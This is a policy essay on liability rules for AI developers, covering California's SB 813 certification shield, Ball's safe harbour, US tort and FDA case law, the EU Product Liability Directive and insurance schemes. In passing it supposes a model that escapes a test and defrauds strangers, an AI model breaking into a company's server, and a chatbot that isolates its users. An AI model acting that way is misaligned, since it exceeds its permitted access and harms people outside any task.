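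Rules cost more to write than a general standard of reasonable care, but they are cheaper for people to follow and for courts to apply. Suppose it costs $3 million to research and write a rule on testing chatbots for emotional dependence. Each dispute then costs $50,000 to decide, compared with $350,000 without the rule, when both sides need experts to argue about what care was reasonable. The rule saves $300,000 per dispute and recovers its cost after ten disputes. Without a rule, each company must also pay lawyers to guess how a court will rule.

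It therefore makes sense to set rules in advance for situations that keep recurring, such as testing each new model for help with biological weapons. For rare or unforeseen situations, waiting takes less work, because lawmakers would otherwise write many rules that nobody needed. A court's decision can then serve as a rule for later cases, and drafters can add it to the written standard. But Ball notes that very few injury cases reach trial, so courts may produce such decisions slowly.

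### The case for protecting developers that pass

California's SB 813 is now a law on the selection of AI auditors, but it originally offered legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 draft, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

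The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become a certifier. Ball, a fellow there, helped develop the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). His own proposal is narrower than the draft. It protects a certified developer only when someone else misuses its model, and not if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer whose model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers would still be liable.

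Ball's argument is partly about legal certainty. If legislators do nothing, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will write the first detailed rules, based on whichever cases happen to reach them. Requiring harm to be foreseeable would do little to limit liability, because almost any crime is a foreseeable use of general intelligence. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.

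He also compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers are not liable for crimes their customers commit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI developers already screen requests with classifiers, while a telephone company does not listen to calls for signs of fraud. A court could reasonably ask whether the developers screened requests carefully.

A second argument is that companies need a reason to volunteer for audits. An audit costs money and may produce documents that help people sue. Legal protection would compensate for both. This argument is much weaker where audits are compulsory, as they will be in Illinois, because the state does not have to persuade companies to take part.

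Finally, protection would create a market for private standard-setters. Ball expects competing certifiers to specialise, try new methods and revise their requirements faster than a legislature could. To deter developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection. But this would also punish careful companies for a competitor's accident, so officials might hesitate to revoke a licence.

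### The harms a shield would cover

A compliance defence would mainly protect developers that passed an audit but were still careless. Developers that dealt properly with a listed hazard would usually win a negligence case anyway, because they took reasonable care, and so would those that caused a harm nobody could have foreseen. A careless developer can pass if the certifier makes a mistake, or if the standard omits a foreseeable hazard or tests for it badly. The argument against the defence is strong because these are the cases where the certificate is least informative.

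In the earlier numerical example, hazards missing from the standard made up five sixths of a conforming developer's remaining risk. A compliance defence would also weaken the incentive to look for them. Suppose the developer in that example could spend $1 million on studying isolation among its users and avoid an expected $5 million in damages. The study is worth the money if users can sue, but if the defence blocks their claims, it saves the company nothing. Someone could also later use the findings to argue that the company had caused the harm knowingly.

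The draft also protected companies that use AI made by others, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar argument about them. In its example, a taxi company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the taxi company or the software's developer. The committee also feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their requirements, and pointed out that "no certification process can anticipate all potential risks".

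This objection is weaker against Ball's version, under which the taxi company and the developer of the lonely users' chatbot would still face claims because neither case involves misuse by a customer. But misuse also takes unforeseen forms. If criminals found a new way to use a certified model for fraud, and the developer carelessly ignored months of warnings, the victims would have to prove gross negligence or recklessness.

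### Why California dropped the shield

The bill lost its protection for certified developers in two steps. First, in April 2025, its author agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption to meet the committee's concerns. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. Only developers would benefit, not the companies using their products.

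The bill then stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May, according to Plural Policy. According to a fiscal note reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption could encourage more claims and make trials more complex, with each eight-hour day in court costing about $10,500. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that the next version would change the type of protection. The version legislators considered in January 2026 offered no protection.

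The reasons for this second step are less well documented, but opposition from both sides probably explains much of it. Trial lawyers and children's advocates objected to the shield, and it did not win over the main business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they found its criteria unclear and disliked the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. After the shield was removed, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

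Legislators later added a much weaker provision, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the enacted text (also on GovBuddy), an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Even this drew objections from the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday. It said that nobody had defined how a standard becomes "identified", and that companies might feel forced to buy audits defensively. It wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. The enacted text says only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

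### Custom and compliance in American courts

American courts have long refused to treat an industry's usual practice as a complete defence. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost two coal barges in a storm on the way from Virginia to New York. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable in 1932 even though most tug owners did not supply radios, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

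The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. If none of them tests chatbots for emotional dependence, a court could find that all of them should have. Such court review is especially useful for frontier AI frameworks, because developers write their own and may all leave out the same expensive test.

Courts treat compliance with safety laws in much the same way. In most states, obeying a statute or regulation is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that a careful company would have done more. Safety laws therefore set a minimum standard, and breaking one is often enough to establish negligence. California's new clause on audits mostly restates this position, which may be why it survived when the shield did not.

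### When a regulator's review gives protection

Two Supreme Court cases about the same company show when American law gives stronger protection from liability. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she sued its maker, Medtronic. The FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to an earlier one, which is how pulse oximeters are usually cleared. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let her claims go ahead. It noted that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full premarket approval, and that the shorter review focused more on equivalence than safety.

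*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had full premarket approval, which meant the FDA had weighed its benefits against its risks and required Medtronic to make it as approved. The Supreme Court held eight to one that federal law barred the Riegels' claims, because a jury could otherwise impose different safety requirements. Patients can still sue a company for violating the FDA's requirements.

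These cases decided whether a federal statute overrides state law, not whether compliance proves care. But their reasoning suggests judging any AI shield by how thoroughly someone reviewed the safety of the product itself. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own plan, which is further from a safety review than the clearance in *Lohr* was. A shield that followed *Riegel* would cover only hazards that a public authority had examined in depth, so the lonely users could still sue.

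Thorough review can fail too. In 2007 Medtronic withdrew a type of heart defibrillator wire that could fracture, although the FDA had approved it through the full process. In 2010 a federal appeals court relied on *Riegel* to dismiss patients' claims. Medtronic had just agreed to settle many of them, but the patients had no right to a trial on whether the design was safe.

### The European Union's new directive

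The EU is extending liability to software without making compliance a general defence. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, counts as a product, but free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not.

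Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The depressed user could therefore claim, but someone who had only lost touch with friends probably could not. A company whose server an AI model had broken into could not claim either.

A court considers safety requirements when it decides whether a product is defective. If the product breached a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. But the court does not presume that a compliant product is safe. Manufacturers can use compliance as a defence only if the law required the feature that made the product defective.

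A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. It must show that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the discovery while the product was under its control, which for software can include the period in which it supplies updates. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, on the equivalent defence in the old directive, that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of industry practice. If a psychologist had published an accessible warning about chatbots and isolation, the invented developer could not escape liability by showing that its staff never read it. Member states can remove this defence for some products.

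The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. A court can order a company to disclose documents, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. That should help someone whose conversations with the chatbot are on record, but not someone whose only evidence is the 9% figure.

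### Designs between immunity and ordinary liability

The table assumes that the invented developer holds a valid certificate but carelessly failed to notice that its chatbot was isolating people.

| Design | Effect of the certificate in court | Could the depressed user still win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence only (SB 813 as enacted) | The jury weighs the audit with everything else | Yes |
| Weak presumption (SB 813 after April 2025) | The court assumes due care until the user offers contrary evidence | Yes, almost as easily |
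| Strong presumption | The user has to show, for example, that the standard was inadequate | Yes, with more evidence |
| Safe harbour for misuse (Ball) | Bars most claims over misuse by others | Yes, because nobody misused the chatbot |
| Complete defence (SB 813 in March 2025) | Bars every claim except for intentional misconduct | No |

A weak presumption in favour of a compliant defendant changes little in a negligence case because the claimant already has to prove carelessness. A strong presumption can still allow claims for harms that the standard missed. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk. A claimant can defeat the presumption by showing that those standards did not adequately protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. If the same rule applied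 to an AI developer, the trial would become a review of whether the written standard was adequate.

Ball also suggests limiting the safe harbour to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers would get only a presumption of reasonable care. This would keep some pressure on them to prevent disasters. But if a model helped criminals defraud thousands of people one at a time, each incident might fall below the threshold, however large the total loss.

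Another option is to give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025 whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, would have given developers conditional immunity for errors made by their AI products. It defines a "model card" as a public document on matters such as a product's training data, evaluations and limitations. Disclosure would help professionals avoid a product's known weaknesses, but a developer can't disclose a hazard it hasn't found.

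Several federal proposals from 2026 would instead broaden developers' duties. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block models and would override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

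Compulsory insurance would help victims when the developer can't pay, which none of these duties does. Suppose the start-up with $200 million in assets had to carry $1 billion of cover. With a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that used up the whole policy, the insurer would have to charge more than $10 million a year. If the insurer charged safer companies less, the start-up would have a reason to spend at least $10 million on removing the risk, up from $2 million without insurance.

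An insurer also has a stronger reason than an auditor to look for hazards that no standard covers, because it loses money when one of them causes a claim. It can avoid that loss by excluding such hazards from the policy, so the law would have to limit exclusions, and insurers may then refuse to sell. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, doctors and day-care centres struggling to find affordable insurance. AI insurers also have very few past losses on which to base prices. If no insurer would sell the required policy, compulsory insurance would effectively ban the activities that require it.

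In the American nuclear industry, each large power plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. AI developers could set up a similar fund. Each would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety, but careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless contributions reflected risk.
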